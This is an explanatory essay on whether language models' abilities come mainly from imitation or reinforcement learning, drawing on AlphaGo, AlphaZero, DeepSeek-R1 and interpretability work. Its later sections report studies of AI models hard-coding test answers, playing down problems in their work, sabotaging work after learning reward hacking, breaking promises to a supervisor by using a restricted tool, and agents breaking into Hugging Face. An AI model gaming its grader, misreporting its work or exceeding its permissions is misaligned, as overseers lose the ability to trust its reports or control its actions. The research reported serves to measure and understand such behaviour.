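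Other work suggests that RL mainly teaches a model when to use reasoning steps it already has, while distillation also teaches it new ones. Venhoff and colleagues (2025) looked for directions in a base model's internal activity that produce particular steps, such as checking a result or returning to an earlier point. They then pushed the model's activity along these directions whenever a reasoning model would have taken those steps. In the best case, this recovered 91% of the difference in mathematics scores between the two models without further training, while intervening at only 12% of tokens, so the base model evidently had most of the steps already.

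There is less evidence about distillation. Park, Jeong and Kang (2025) studied attention heads, the components that move information between positions in the text. They found that distillation and SFT steadily added heads that specialised in reasoning, whereas GRPO activated fewer heads and dropped many of them as training went on. A new head may carry out an old reasoning step in another way rather than add a new kind of step. Learning when to use a step is also important. In Venhoff and colleagues' experiment, the reasoning model supplied the timing, and without it the base model could carry out the steps but scored lower.

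## The record of full-scale systems

Researchers can train a small model many times and change one thing each time, but a leading system usually has a single training history. No company repeats that training without one stage just to measure the stage's effect. These histories are like medical case reports, which show that a combination of treatments worked on one patient but rarely show what each treatment contributed. The most informative histories come from board games, where DeepMind trained related systems with and without human games.

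### Human games first

AlphaGo, DeepMind's program for the board game Go, began with imitation. Silver, Huang and colleagues (2016), in *Mastering the game of Go with deep neural networks and tree search*, trained a network to predict human players' moves in 30 million positions from an online Go server. On new positions it picked the human's move 57.0% of the time, against 44.4% for the best earlier program. They then improved a copy of this network with the policy gradient. The copy played against randomly chosen earlier versions of itself, and each of its moves earned +1 if the copy won the game and −1 if it lost.

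The copy trained further by reinforcement learning won more than 80% of its games against the original imitation network. Without looking ahead, it also won 85% of its games against Pachi, an open-source program that ran 100,000 simulations per move. The best earlier network trained only by imitation had won 11% of its games against Pachi.

Self-play helped in a second way, by supplying data. AlphaGo also needed a network that predicts the winner from a position. When the researchers trained this network on human games, it memorised their outcomes, because successive positions in a game are nearly identical and share one result. Its error was 0.19 on the training games and 0.37 on new ones. When they instead trained it on 30 million self-play positions, each from a different game, its error was 0.226 on the training positions and 0.234 on new ones.

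The finished program used both networks to guide a search through possible continuations. The imitation network was better than the RL version at suggesting moves for this search, although it played much worse on its own. Silver and colleagues suggest that this is because people consider a varied set of promising moves, whereas RL concentrates on the single best one. Later studies measured a similar loss of variety in language models, where RL raised pass@1 and lowered pass@k. AlphaGo beat the European champion Fan Hui 5–0 in October 2015, and a later version, AlphaGo Lee, beat Lee Sedol, the winner of 18 international titles, 4–1 in March 2016.

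### Self-play alone

AlphaGo Zero used no human games. *Mastering the Game of Go without Human Knowledge* (Silver, Schrittwieser and colleagues, 2017) describes how a network started from random parameters and played 4.9 million games against itself over three days. The network overtook AlphaGo Lee after 36 hours. A larger network then trained for 40 days on 29 million games.

Later that year, Silver, Hubert and colleagues applied a more general version, AlphaZero, to chess, shogi (Japanese chess) and Go in *Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm* (2017). After four hours of training, AlphaZero surpassed Stockfish, the strongest chess program of the time.

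| System | Human games in training | Opponent | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| AlphaGo Lee | Yes | Lee Sedol | 4–1 |
| AlphaGo Zero, 3 days | None | AlphaGo Lee | 100–0 |
| AlphaGo Zero, 40 days | None | AlphaGo Master | 89–11 |
| AlphaZero, chess | None | Stockfish | 28 wins, 72 draws, no losses |
| AlphaZero, shogi | None | Elmo | 90 wins, 2 draws, 8 losses |
| AlphaZero, Go | None | AlphaGo Zero, 3 days | 60–40 |

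AlphaGo Zero learned without human games, but it also had a better network than AlphaGo Lee, so its 100–0 win can't be credited to the change in data alone. In a separate test on one fixed set of games, a newer type of network added over 600 Elo points, and combining the networks that suggested moves and judged positions added about 600 more. (Elo is a rating scale on which a lead of 200 points means winning about three games in four.) The version of AlphaGo Zero trained for 40 days rated about 1,450 points above AlphaGo Lee, so the network's design may explain much of that lead.

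AlphaGo Master is a closer comparison because it used the same kind of network, search and RL as AlphaGo Zero. Unlike AlphaGo Zero, it started from human games and received hand-designed descriptions of the position. Its Elo rating was 4,858, compared with 5,185 for AlphaGo Zero. Human games were evidently unnecessary for reaching AlphaGo Zero's level. It is less clear whether they made Master weaker, since the hand-designed inputs might have done so instead.

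The cleanest comparison was with a second network that had the same design as AlphaGo Zero's but was trained to imitate human moves. On professional games, the imitator predicted the move correctly 54.3% of the time and the self-taught network 49.0%. Yet the self-taught player was beating the imitator within 24 hours of training. It was also better at predicting who would win the professionals' games, with an error of 0.177 against 0.207. (These error figures come from the results table; the paper's text has them reversed.) A network that predicts people's moves has to learn their habits and mistakes, and only some of what it learns helps it win. However, the imitator learned from amateurs' games, so a network that copied only top professionals might have played better.

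AlphaGo Zero rediscovered much of what people know about Go, including standard corner sequences, and later came to favor previously unknown variations over them. It learned ladders, a simple kind of chase across the board, only late in training, although human beginners learn them in their first lessons. AlphaZero also discovered the twelve most popular human chess openings. These programs show that a learner can rebuild a large body of human knowledge from reward alone and then go beyond it. However, each instance of AlphaZero played only one type of game.

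### How search and imitation work together

AlphaGo Zero did not use the plain policy gradient. It improved by imitating the results of its own search. Before each move, the program ran 1,600 simulations. Each simulation moved down the tree of possible continuations, at every step choosing the move with the highest value of

$$Q(s,a) + c\,P(s,a)\,\frac{\sqrt{\sum_b N(s,b)}}{1 + N(s,a)}$$

Here $P(s,a)$ is the probability the network gives to move $a$ in position $s$, $N(s,a)$ is the number of simulations that have already tried it, $Q(s,a)$ is the average evaluation of the positions it led to, and $c$ is a constant. The search first tries moves with high $P(s,a)$, then runs more simulations of moves that lead to good positions and fewer of the others. When the search ends, each move's share of the simulations becomes its search probability $\pi_a$. These probabilities usually favour much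 stronger moves than $P(s,a)$ does.

When the game is over, training adjusts the network to reduce the loss

$$(z - v)^2 - \sum_a \pi_a \log p_a$$

plus a small penalty on large parameters. The first term trains the network's forecast $v$ to match the actual result $z$. The second is an imitation loss like the one used in pretraining, with the search as the demonstrator. Suppose the network gives a move a probability of 5%, but the search spends 800 of its 1,600 simulations on it. The network then learns to give it 50%. The next search starts from this better guess and can spend its simulations on other questions, so the teacher stays ahead of the student.

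Search raised AlphaGo Zero's rating from 3,055 to 5,185. Without search, the network always played its most likely move and rated about the same as the version of AlphaGo that beat Fan Hui. Search also provided the rich training signal described earlier. The results of 4.9 million games carry at most 4.9 million bits, but the three-day run trained on about 1.4 billion sampled positions, each with a target probability for every move.

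AlphaGo Zero's loss is partly that of an imitation learner, but the source of its data makes it a reinforcement learner, because it generated every position through its own play and the rules of Go determined every result.

### What Go made easy

This loop depends on several features of the game. The program has the exact rules, so it can compute the board that follows any move without playing it. Simulated games need no human labour, but they do need a lot of computing. AlphaZero used 5,000 specialised chips to generate games and only 64 newer ones to train on them. Every game also has a clear result, although DeepMind had to change the scoring to ensure this, because the usual rules do not define a score for every board on which a game might stop. A program that plays itself also always has an opponent of its own strength, so it can win some of its games from the start.

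Most work done in language has none of these features. In August 2024 the programmer Simon Willison quoted Andrej Karpathy, a co-founder of OpenAI, arguing that nobody had yet convincingly shown RL on a production language model in an open domain. Karpathy asked how one would compute an objective reward for summarising an article or telling a joke. He didn't count training on human preferences, because a model that predicts what raters like is only a proxy for success, and the language model soon learns to exploit it.

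Formal mathematics is the domain most like Go, because a program can check whether a proof written in a formal language is correct. DeepMind's AlphaProof began with about 100,000 formal proofs by human mathematicians and then generated about 100 million more by interacting with a proof checker. *Olympiad-Level Formal Mathematical Reasoning with Reinforcement Learning* reports that AlphaProof solved three of the five non-geometry problems at the 2024 International Mathematical Olympiad, including the hardest in the competition. Its combined score with a geometry program was equivalent to a silver medal, though the computation took days. AlphaProof had exact rules and a clear result, as in Go, but it had no opponent to keep its problems at the right difficulty, and it started with human proofs.

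### DeepSeek-R1-Zero and R1

DeepSeek's R1-Zero skipped supervised fine-tuning but still depended on human data, unlike AlphaGo Zero, which its name recalls. Its base model has 671 billion parameters, of which 37 billion are active for any one token, and was trained on 14.8 trillion tokens of web pages and e-books. *DeepSeek-R1 incentivizes reasoning in LLMs through reinforcement learning* (2025) explains that this text included a great deal of mathematics and code, and therefore many examples of reasoning. According to the paper, the base model could already produce plausible candidate solutions, and RL identified and strengthened the good ones. This is close to what the coverage theorems would predict.

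For mathematics and programming problems, the model received a reward of 1 for a correct answer and 0 otherwise, according to Science News' *A look under the hood of DeepSeek's AI models doesn't provide all the answers*. During training, its single-attempt score on AIME 2024 rose from 15.6% to 77.9%, according to AI Paper Delta's summary of the paper.

DeepSeek left out SFT because written solutions often omit the solver's checking and reconsidering, so a model that copies them may learn to skip these steps. The researchers also left out AlphaGo's second component, a network that predicts the result partway through a game. A reasoning model often retracts what it has written, so an unfinished attempt is poor evidence of how it will end. R1-Zero therefore learned from final answers alone, using GRPO to compare groups of attempts.

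They kept a penalty on moving away from a reference model, but periodically replaced that reference with the latest version of the model in training. A penalty with a moving reference slows the model's departure from its base but sets no fixed limit on it. With a penalty strength of 0.1, the best policy multiplies the reference model's odds of a right answer by about 22,000. If training reached that policy, reset the reference to it and then reached the new optimum, the total factor would be 22,000 squared.

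R1-Zero's answers were hard to read and mixed languages. The researchers suspect the cause was the pretraining text, which was mostly Chinese and English, since the reward didn't depend on which language the model used. For R1, they added back imitation. They trained the base model on a small set of readable demonstrations, ran RL, trained on about 800,000 examples, and ran RL again. They also added a reward for staying in one language.

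R1 scored 79.8% on the same mathematics test, according to Nature Asia. That differs from R1-Zero's score by about half a problem out of 30. So the demonstrations made the model easier to use without noticeably improving its mathematics. R1 still sometimes mixed languages and had improved little at software engineering.

Comparing the two models is therefore close to a controlled test of SFT, at least for competition mathematics, where SFT turned out to be nearly unnecessary. Both models were pretrained, so the comparison doesn't show how much pretraining contributed.

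It is also unclear whose reasoning the base model imitated. Scientific American's *Secrets of DeepSeek AI Model Revealed in Landmark Paper* (2025) mentions media reports that OpenAI researchers believed DeepSeek had trained R1 on outputs from OpenAI's models. DeepSeek's researchers write that they did not deliberately add synthetic text to the pretraining data, but that some of the web pages they collected contained many answers generated by OpenAI's models. If so, part of what the base model learned by imitation may have come from OpenAI's RL.

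### How much computing power goes to RL

According to Understanding AI, developers in spring 2023 built software agents called BabyAGI and AutoGPT, which repeatedly prompted GPT-4 to plan and carry out a task. GPT-4 could write a sensible list of steps but lost track of them, and by the end of the year most people had given up on these programs. Working agents appeared in the second half of 2024. The head of the company behind one of them, Bolt.new, said the company had tried to build such a product early that year but found the models too inaccurate, then tested a newer generation and found them good enough.

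This happened while companies were moving computing power from pretraining to RL, which fits the idea that practice teaches a model to recover from its own mistakes, but much else changed at the same time. The research firm SemiAnalysis reported that Anthropic had trained a large model, Claude 3.5 Opus, and instead of releasing it, used it to write training data and judge answers for the smaller Claude 3.5 Sonnet. If that is right, part of the improvement in one of the models that made agents practical came from a stronger teacher.

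Companies have disclosed only a few figures on how they divide their computing power:

- DeepSeek gave about 101,000 GPU hours for R1-Zero's RL. Pretraining the base model had taken about 2.66 million hours on the same type of chip, so the RL run cost about 4% as much. In December 2025 the company put post-training for its V3.2 model at more than 10% of the cost of pretraining.
- xAI said in July 2025 that it had run RL for Grok 4 at the scale of pretraining.
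- OpenAI said in April 2025 that it had increased training compute for o3's RL by another factor of ten. That gives the growth from one model to the next, but not the share.

All other figures are estimates. In public discussion in 2026, people outside the leading developers guessed that RL took about 20% of those companies' training compute, and some guessed more than half. The lower guess was based on published models and inferences from indirect evidence, and nobody could give a firm source for the higher one. Both are compatible with the disclosed shares, which include 4% at one company in early 2025 and near half at another later that year.

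Spending on demonstrations is even harder to estimate. DeepSeek had trained a model without them but chose to use them again for R1. Outsiders believe that the leading developers still buy worked reasoning from experts, and by one estimate each developer spends 10 to 15 billion dollars a year on data. That figure includes both demonstrations and the construction of RL environments, so it doesn't show how much goes to each.

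### New results in mathematics

By 2026 language models had produced new results on well-known problems, which they would not have done if they could only reproduce what people had written. The problems included the unit distance conjecture, which concerns how many pairs among a given number of points in a plane can be exactly one unit apart, and the Jacobian conjecture, which concerns when a map built from polynomials can be reversed.

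The model's reasoning on the Jacobian conjecture apparently remained unpublished, which left mathematicians puzzled about how it had found the answer.

Outsiders also know very little about how the developers trained the models behind such results. The developers very likely used both pretraining and RL, but they have not disclosed how much of each they used, the training problems or the rewards. The results therefore show that a system built on human text can go beyond what people had written, but not which part of its training made this possible.

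A published proof shows that a system succeeded at least once, but not how many attempts it made, which makes it even harder to separate the contributions of imitation learning and RL. If RL had raised the chance of success per attempt from one in a million to one in a thousand, the base model could have found the same proof with a thousand times as many attempts. Only a company that gave its base model the same search and checks could tell how much RL had contributed.

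### The era of experience

David Silver, who led the work on AlphaGo, and Richard Sutton, a founder of modern RL, made the best-known argument that reward will matter more than imitation from now on. In *Welcome to the Era of Experience* (April 2025), they wrote that imitating people can reproduce many human abilities but probably can't exceed them across many important subjects. They argued that developers had used up, or soon would use up, most of the text good enough to improve a strong model, and that human data by definition lacks new theorems and technologies. They concluded that a growing system needs data that improves as it does, which can come only from its own interaction with the world.

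"Welcome to the Era of Experience" divides the history of AI into three periods. In the era of simulation, systems such as AlphaZero discovered their own knowledge but were limited to closed problems with a precise reward. In the era of human data, systems became general but lost the ability to discover their own knowledge. Systems in the era of experience should have both strengths. They would learn over months or years instead of single conversations, act through computers and instruments, and plan in terms of the consequences of their actions.

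Much of the argument concerns where rewards come from. If an expert scores cake recipes just by reading them, a system can never learn a recipe that is better than the expert realises. It could learn one if people baked the cakes and reported whether they tasted good. Silver and Sutton call this kind of reward grounded, because it measures what an action led to. They accept that people must still choose the goals. For instance, a user might ask to get fitter, and a learned function would translate this into some combination of heart rate, sleep and steps, then adjust the combination according to how satisfied the user was.

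They also argue that copying human reasoning can limit a system. A system trained on the thinking of 5,000 years ago might have explained a physical problem by spirits, and one trained on the thinking of 300 years ago by Newton's mechanics. People moved from one explanation to the next by testing predictions, so a system that only copies today's reasoning would inherit its errors. In a lecture reported by Physics World, Silver added that giving a machine existing human knowledge doesn't explain how it can learn to solve problems for itself.

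"Welcome to the Era of Experience" draws a stronger conclusion than its examples support. AlphaProof generated a thousand times as many proofs as the 100,000 it received from people, but the ratio is little evidence of which mattered more, since without the human proofs it might have had nothing to build on. The paper also quotes DeepSeek's remark that R1-Zero developed its strategies from incentives without explicit teaching, although its base model had been trained on trillions of tokens of human text. No language model has yet repeated AlphaGo Zero's success in starting reinforcement learning from random parameters.

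Sceptics have replied mainly that, as of mid-2026, nobody had demonstrated the common assumption that a language model will eventually master every field that has an automatic check, even one far from anything people have thought about. AlphaGo Zero built an entire body of Go knowledge in three days, whereas language models, in their view, absorb knowledge that people built over centuries, and RL then adjusts it slightly. They pointed out that mathematicians who read an AI-written proof usually understand it with the concepts they already have, while a teenager would need years of study to follow advanced number theory.

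The new results in mathematics weaken part of this reply. When a finished system answers questions that specialists had left open, it is hard to be confident that RL made only a slight adjustment. The strict claim that nobody has shown mastery of a field far from human thought still holds. People posed the unit distance and Jacobian conjectures in human terms, within fields with a large literature. An answer that experts can follow using concepts they already have is a new result within an existing body of ideas, and is not comparable to what happened in Go.

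The strict claim is also difficult to test, because people must usually understand a field well before they can write an automatic check for it. Invented games are an exception. Developers could give a language model a new formal game with an exact referee and no literature, let it practise, and compare it with an AlphaZero-style learner that starts from nothing. If the language model reached a high level with strategies that nobody could trace to human text, those strategies would have to come from reward. Developers could also remove a whole branch of mathematics from the pretraining data and see how much of it RL with a proof checker can rebuild. This would require a full pretraining run, and it would be the first experiment on a large language model to include the missing control.

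## What models' reasoning and behaviour reveal about their training

Nobody has run that experiment, so people have looked for evidence that is easier to get, in how finished models think and act. A reasoning model writes a long trace before its answer, mostly in ordinary language. One argument, from July 2026, is that this is evidence that imitation still supplies most of what models can do. Imitation produces readable traces because people wrote the original text to be understood. A reward for the final answer doesn't depend on how the trace reads, so heavy RL would probably make the trace drift towards whatever works best for the model. If RL had completely reshaped the trace, it might look like unrelated tokens from several languages. Real traces can be odd, but they are much closer to normal prose, so RL has apparently had far less influence than imitation.

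Some researchers reason in the opposite direction: they think models get most of their abilities from imitation, and conclude that reasoning traces will stay readable for some time. Either inference may be sound, but using each to support the other would be circular.

### Why a trace might stay readable anyway

The weak step in this argument is the expectation that RL will make reasoning traces drift away from English. In the policy-gradient formula, a choice of words that doesn't affect the reward is, on average, neither reinforced nor discouraged. If English works about as well as any alternative, a trace can stay in English through a great deal of RL. Drift needs a cause, such as chance or a length penalty that favours dropping words. DeepSeek-R1-Zero did mix languages when its reward ignored language, but it had learned those languages in pretraining.

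The transformer architecture is another reason models reason in words. A transformer passes each token through a fixed number of layers, so a long chain of reasoning has to go through the tokens it writes, and pretraining has already taught it to use those tokens as language. RL could greatly change how the model judges approaches to a problem and still leave it writing sentences, just as mathematicians and chess players have hunches they can't put into words but write their notes in ordinary language. Developers chose this architecture partly because it makes pretraining efficient, since the network can process all the tokens of a document in parallel. The reasoning is therefore readable partly because developers wanted efficient pretraining, which is separate from what the model learns in pretraining.

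A readable trace can be a poor record of a model's reasoning. It may skip steps, use a familiar word in a new sense, or include reasons that had no effect on the answer.

Developers also train for readability. DeepSeek did this with R1, which was still about as good at competition mathematics as R1-Zero. These two models are hard to reconcile with the July argument, because both learned to solve competition problems mostly through RL, and a modest amount of extra training made R1 much easier to read.

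Despite these objections, we can draw the weaker conclusion that RL has probably not rebuilt the models' reasoning from the ground up, as self-play did for Go, because concepts that no person had ever used would be hard to express in words that people can follow.

### How traces change during RL

RL may produce odd traces by compressing them, so that each token carries more information. The entropy of the tokens should then rise. But in a small experiment with Qwen3-4B, the reasoning version's traces had about 0.7 bits less entropy per token than those of a version without RL that was prompted to think before answering. This is weak evidence against compression, because the measure ignores the order of the tokens. RL might also remove decorative words, which would lower the entropy, before it compresses anything important. In addition, Qwen3-4B learned much of its reasoning by distillation,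 so its style is partly a copy of its teacher's.

The content of a reasoning trace can change even when its language doesn't. OpenAI reports that by the end of a capabilities-focused RL run, its model sometimes reasoned at length about tests and oversight. Researchers could read this reasoning, but it was so elaborate that they found it hard to tell whether the model thought it was being evaluated.

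*What Does an LLM Learn from Reinforcement Learning?* (2026) used a sparse autoencoder, a tool that breaks a network's internal activity into features that people can often interpret. Measured with the same set of features throughout training, the changes from RL were small and gradual, and mostly affected formatting features in the network's late layers. Adjusting those features directly, a technique called steering, recovered about 80% of the gain from RL.

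This is better evidence than readability that RL mostly drew on what the model already had. But much of the measured gain may have come from better formatting, since base models often lose marks for right answers in the wrong form. A fixed set of features could also miss a new kind of computation that none of them corresponds to.

Beren Millidge, chief technology officer of the AI company Zyphra, gave a similar figure for mid-training in a discussion hosted by Patel (2026), *AI researchers debate how close we are to recursive self-improvement*. He said that reasoning data written by models already takes a model about 80% of the way to the final RL checkpoint. This is an insider's estimate, and some of the data presumably came from models that had already been through RL.

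### Human faults and score-seeking faults

A model's behaviour may also indicate how it was trained. A model that imitates people should go wrong in the ways that people do. RL reinforces whatever raises the score, including tricks the developer never intended, so a model shaped by RL should go wrong by pursuing the score. Microsoft's Bing chatbot of early 2023, known as Sydney, reportedly had no RL training. It went wrong in alarming but recognisably human ways, quarrelling with users and telling a reporter that it loved him.

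Redwood Research's *Risk from fitness-seeking AIs* describes current models that routinely hard-code the answers to a program's tests, train on the test set or play down problems in their work. It says this behaviour is still somewhat incoherent, but increasingly looks as if it comes from a motive to perform well in training and evaluations. Redwood Research's *Fitness-Seekers* warns against assuming that such a model is motivated by reward itself, because several similar motives are at least as plausible.

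The kind of fault a model shows is not reliable evidence of whether imitation or reinforcement learning produced it. People cheat in exams, and the web has a lot of text about it, so a model trained only by imitation could learn to game a test. Imitation can also produce faults unlike ordinary human weaknesses. *Reward Hacking Without Egregious Misalignment in an RL-Only Setting* describes an experiment in which supervised fine-tuning on insecure code led models to give malicious advice and assert that humans should be enslaved.

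Anthropic researchers found in 2025 that reward hacking, which means exploiting flaws in the scoring, spread to other misconduct. Models that learned to cheat in real production coding environments went on to sabotage work and cooperate with malicious users. The UK's AI Security Institute tried to reproduce this with open models of 7 to 120 billion parameters. The models reliably learned to hack the reward, but the wider misconduct was much less consistent. Anthropic's models had also trained on synthetic documents, so imitation may have contributed to their wider misconduct.

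Shared habits of style can be more specific clues than faults, because they can show whose text a model copied. In the same discussion, John Schulman said that models trained with RL keep reusing the same story themes and character names, according to 张's Chinese report on the conversation, *我们距离RSI还有多远？*. He added that open-weight models all write like Claude because many of them learned from its outputs.

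### Testing whether a model follows its grader

When a grader, the automated process that scores a model's work, rewards the behaviour developers intend, a model that aims to do what they intend acts the same as one that aims for a high score. Observing good behaviour therefore can't distinguish the two. Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, distinguished them by changing what models believed about the grader. They define reward-seeking as how much changing those beliefs changes a model's behaviour.

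The researchers made two copies of a model and trained each on synthetic news articles, papers and textbooks. One copy's documents described a grader that rewards list comprehensions, a compact way of writing a loop in the programming language Python, and users who prefer ordinary for-loops. The other copy's documents said the reverse. Both copies then wrote code, with no mention of these preferences in the prompt. For a feature $f$, the measure is

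$$\text{grader gap} = \text{rate}_f(\text{grader wants } f,\ \text{user doesn't}) - \text{rate}_f(\text{user wants } f,\ \text{grader doesn't})$$

If the first copy used list comprehensions 70% of the time and the second 30%, the gap would be 40 points in the grader's favour. The comparison needs both copies, since one alone might write more list comprehensions because the documents had made them more familiar or because it inferred that users liked them too. The researchers put the beliefs in training documents because a capable model may realise it is being tested if its prompt states a preference. *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs* (2026), a shorter account of the work, describes a check of the method on three models trained to please the user, the grader and OpenAI's leadership respectively. On short programming tasks, each model showed the largest gap in favour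 of the party it had learned to please.

They then tested several checkpoints from a capabilities-focused RL run of OpenAI's o3 that included no safety training. Averaged over 14 coding evaluations and three features of coding style, the gap in the grader's favour tended to grow from early to late checkpoints. When the documents described a conflict between two other parties, such as users and developers, the gap between them changed comparatively little.

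In a further test, of honesty, the model had to promise a supervisor not to use a restricted tool, but could complete its task only by using it. An early checkpoint broke the promise 40% of the time after learning from documents that the grader rewarded finishing the task, and 24% after learning that it rewarded honesty. For a late checkpoint the rates were 87% and 9%, so the gap grew from 16 points to 78. Documents about honesty probably made both checkpoints more honest in general. The late checkpoint's rate was already close to 87% before it read any documents, so most of its gap came from behaving more honestly when it believed the grader rewarded honesty.

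The rise in reward-seeking during the RL run is good evidence that the run changed what o3 responded to. The presence of reward-seeking alone would not have shown this, because the three models with known loyalties had acquired them through SFT. Reward-seeking may also have risen because later checkpoints were better at recognising when a grader's preference applied, which would be partly a gain in understanding. The flat results for other parties don't rule this out, because a model with no preference between users and developers would show no gap however well it understood them.

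Models trained to hack their rewards also showed larger gaps. On one feature, the average gap for the open model gpt-oss-120b rose from 33 points to 86, while Kimi K2.5 changed far less. In evaluations aimed at reward-seeking, two o3 checkpoints reasoned openly about graders in 30–32% of transcripts but took actions aimed at the grader in 39–42%, so reading the reasoning traces alone would have missed some of this behaviour.

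The results may not apply to newer models. Schoen, a co-author, notes that o3 almost certainly had no training with multiple agents. In July 2026, OpenAI agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Schoen says some of their behaviour did not fit a simple picture of one agent pursuing reward on its current task.

### Why a trait spreads

Some researchers now treat RL like natural selection. According to *The behavioral selection model for predicting AI motivations*, a pattern of thought spreads to the extent that the behaviour it leads to causes training to select it, and its final frequency also depends on how likely it was beforehand.

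*Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) gives a formula for GRPO. Suppose a behaviour appears in a fraction $\pi$ of attempts, and let $g$ be the difference in average advantage between attempts with it and attempts without it. Each batch then changes the log-odds $L$ of the behaviour by about

$$\Delta L \approx 2\kappa\eta\, g\, \pi(1-\pi)$$

where $\kappa\eta$ is a constant of the training setup. The factor $\pi(1-\pi)$ arises because training must compare attempts with the behaviour to attempts without it. It is 0.25 for a behaviour in half of all attempts and about 0.01 for one in a hundredth, so the common behaviour's log-odds change 25 times as fast for the same advantage. If $g$ stays constant, a behaviour that starts ten times rarer takes about ten times as long to become common.

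The report uses the same reasoning to predict that the reward itself should rise in proportion to its spread within each group of attempts. With the constant of proportionality fitted on a single run, the predictions correlated at 0.79 with the actual gains in each part of the reward across 318 runs. Most of the behaviours were already present after SFT, but RL could greatly change their frequency. This fits the idea that models learn candidate behaviours through imitation, and the reward then determines which become more common.

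An increase in some trait during RL doesn't prove that the reward favoured it. *Toy models of initialisation effects on RL dynamics* considers two ways of completing a task that get the same reward but differ in a trait that the reward ignores. If a model begins by using one way in 60% of attempts and the other in 20%, both gain probability at the expense of failures, but the more common way gets more reinforcement, so the gap between them widens.

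Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026), by Teun van der Weij and colleagues, presents a formal framework called Trait Selection Decomposition. It breaks down changes in a trait's frequency into the training pressures behind them, so that developers can act on the pressure that makes an unwanted trait more common. The researchers tested the framework on several RL pipelines and models.

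*Physics of RL* uses a toy model to study when RL should favour reasoning about reward over behaviour that earns reward without such reasoning. It hypothesises that more varied training makes reward-seeking more likely to emerge. As a simplified illustration, suppose each batch raises the odds of a strategy that succeeds in it by 1%, and training lasts 1,000 batches. With 100 environments, a trick that works in only one of them gets 10 batches, and its odds rise by about 10%. The strategy of working out what the grader checks and supplying it succeeds in every environment, so it gets all 1,000 batches and its odds rise about 21,000-fold. It would overtake the tricks even if it started a thousand times rarer. With a single environment, both strategies would get all 1,000 batches, so the trick would remain more common.

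In the toy model, reward-seeking could start at a lower probability and still dominate after training if the training was varied enough. The boundary between cases where it dominated and cases where it didn't was nearly a straight line on logarithmic axes.

The prediction assumes that the general strategy is a single mechanism inside the network, so that practice in one environment makes it more likely in the others. The prediction also applies to strategies other than reward-seeking. A reader pointed out in a comment on *Physics of RL* that a model could have another aim that produces behaviour that generalises well, without thinking about reward. Doing what the user asked also works in most environments. Varied training would favour reward-seeking over this only where the grader rewards something other than what the user wants, so the accuracy of graders matters at least as much as the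 variety of tasks. The o3 results are compatible with the theory but don't test it, because the checkpoints came from one run and differed in how much RL they had received.

RL can also make good traits generalise. OpenAI found that rewarding traits such as truthfulness and acceptance of correction in realistic scenarios improved results on several other alignment tests. Samyani and Jozdien (2026), in *Beneficial Trait RL*, reproduced this on the open model GPT-OSS-20B with 100 updates, though two other models improved much less. They suspect that their synthetic data was not good enough for the newer models, which also had less room to improve. The result counts against the claim that RL always makes models ruthless. But a model that had learned to recognise what alignment graders reward would also do better on such tests, so a measurement like the grader gap would be needed to distinguish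 this from better traits.

### Small changes with large effects

The two copies of the late o3 checkpoint had the same RL training and differed only in what they had read about the grader. That difference changed the rate of promise-breaking by 78 points, so the test measured the model's choice rather than its programming skill. Such evidence can show that RL changed a model's dispositions, but not how much of the model's ability came from RL.

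Even if imitation supplies most of a model's ability and RL adds only a tiny part of its information, RL could determine much of what the model uses that ability for, because goals may take very little information to specify. Changing one sign in a chess program can make it use everything it encodes about chess to pick losing moves. A rule such as "when the grader and the user disagree, follow the grader" is also short, while a list of the specialities of every bakery in Norway would take many more bits without changing the model's goals. A model that gets nearly all its information from human text may therefore not remain mostly human in character, though some people take comfort from expecting that it will.

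Pretraining supplies goals as well. A base model will continue "I'm cold" with a plan to put on a coat, and once a program lets the model act, such a prediction can become an action. If RL gradually weakens these human patterns, the important question is how fast, and nobody has a good theoretical limit on the speed. The o3 run is one of the few public measurements of this process, and it covers a model trained without safety training.
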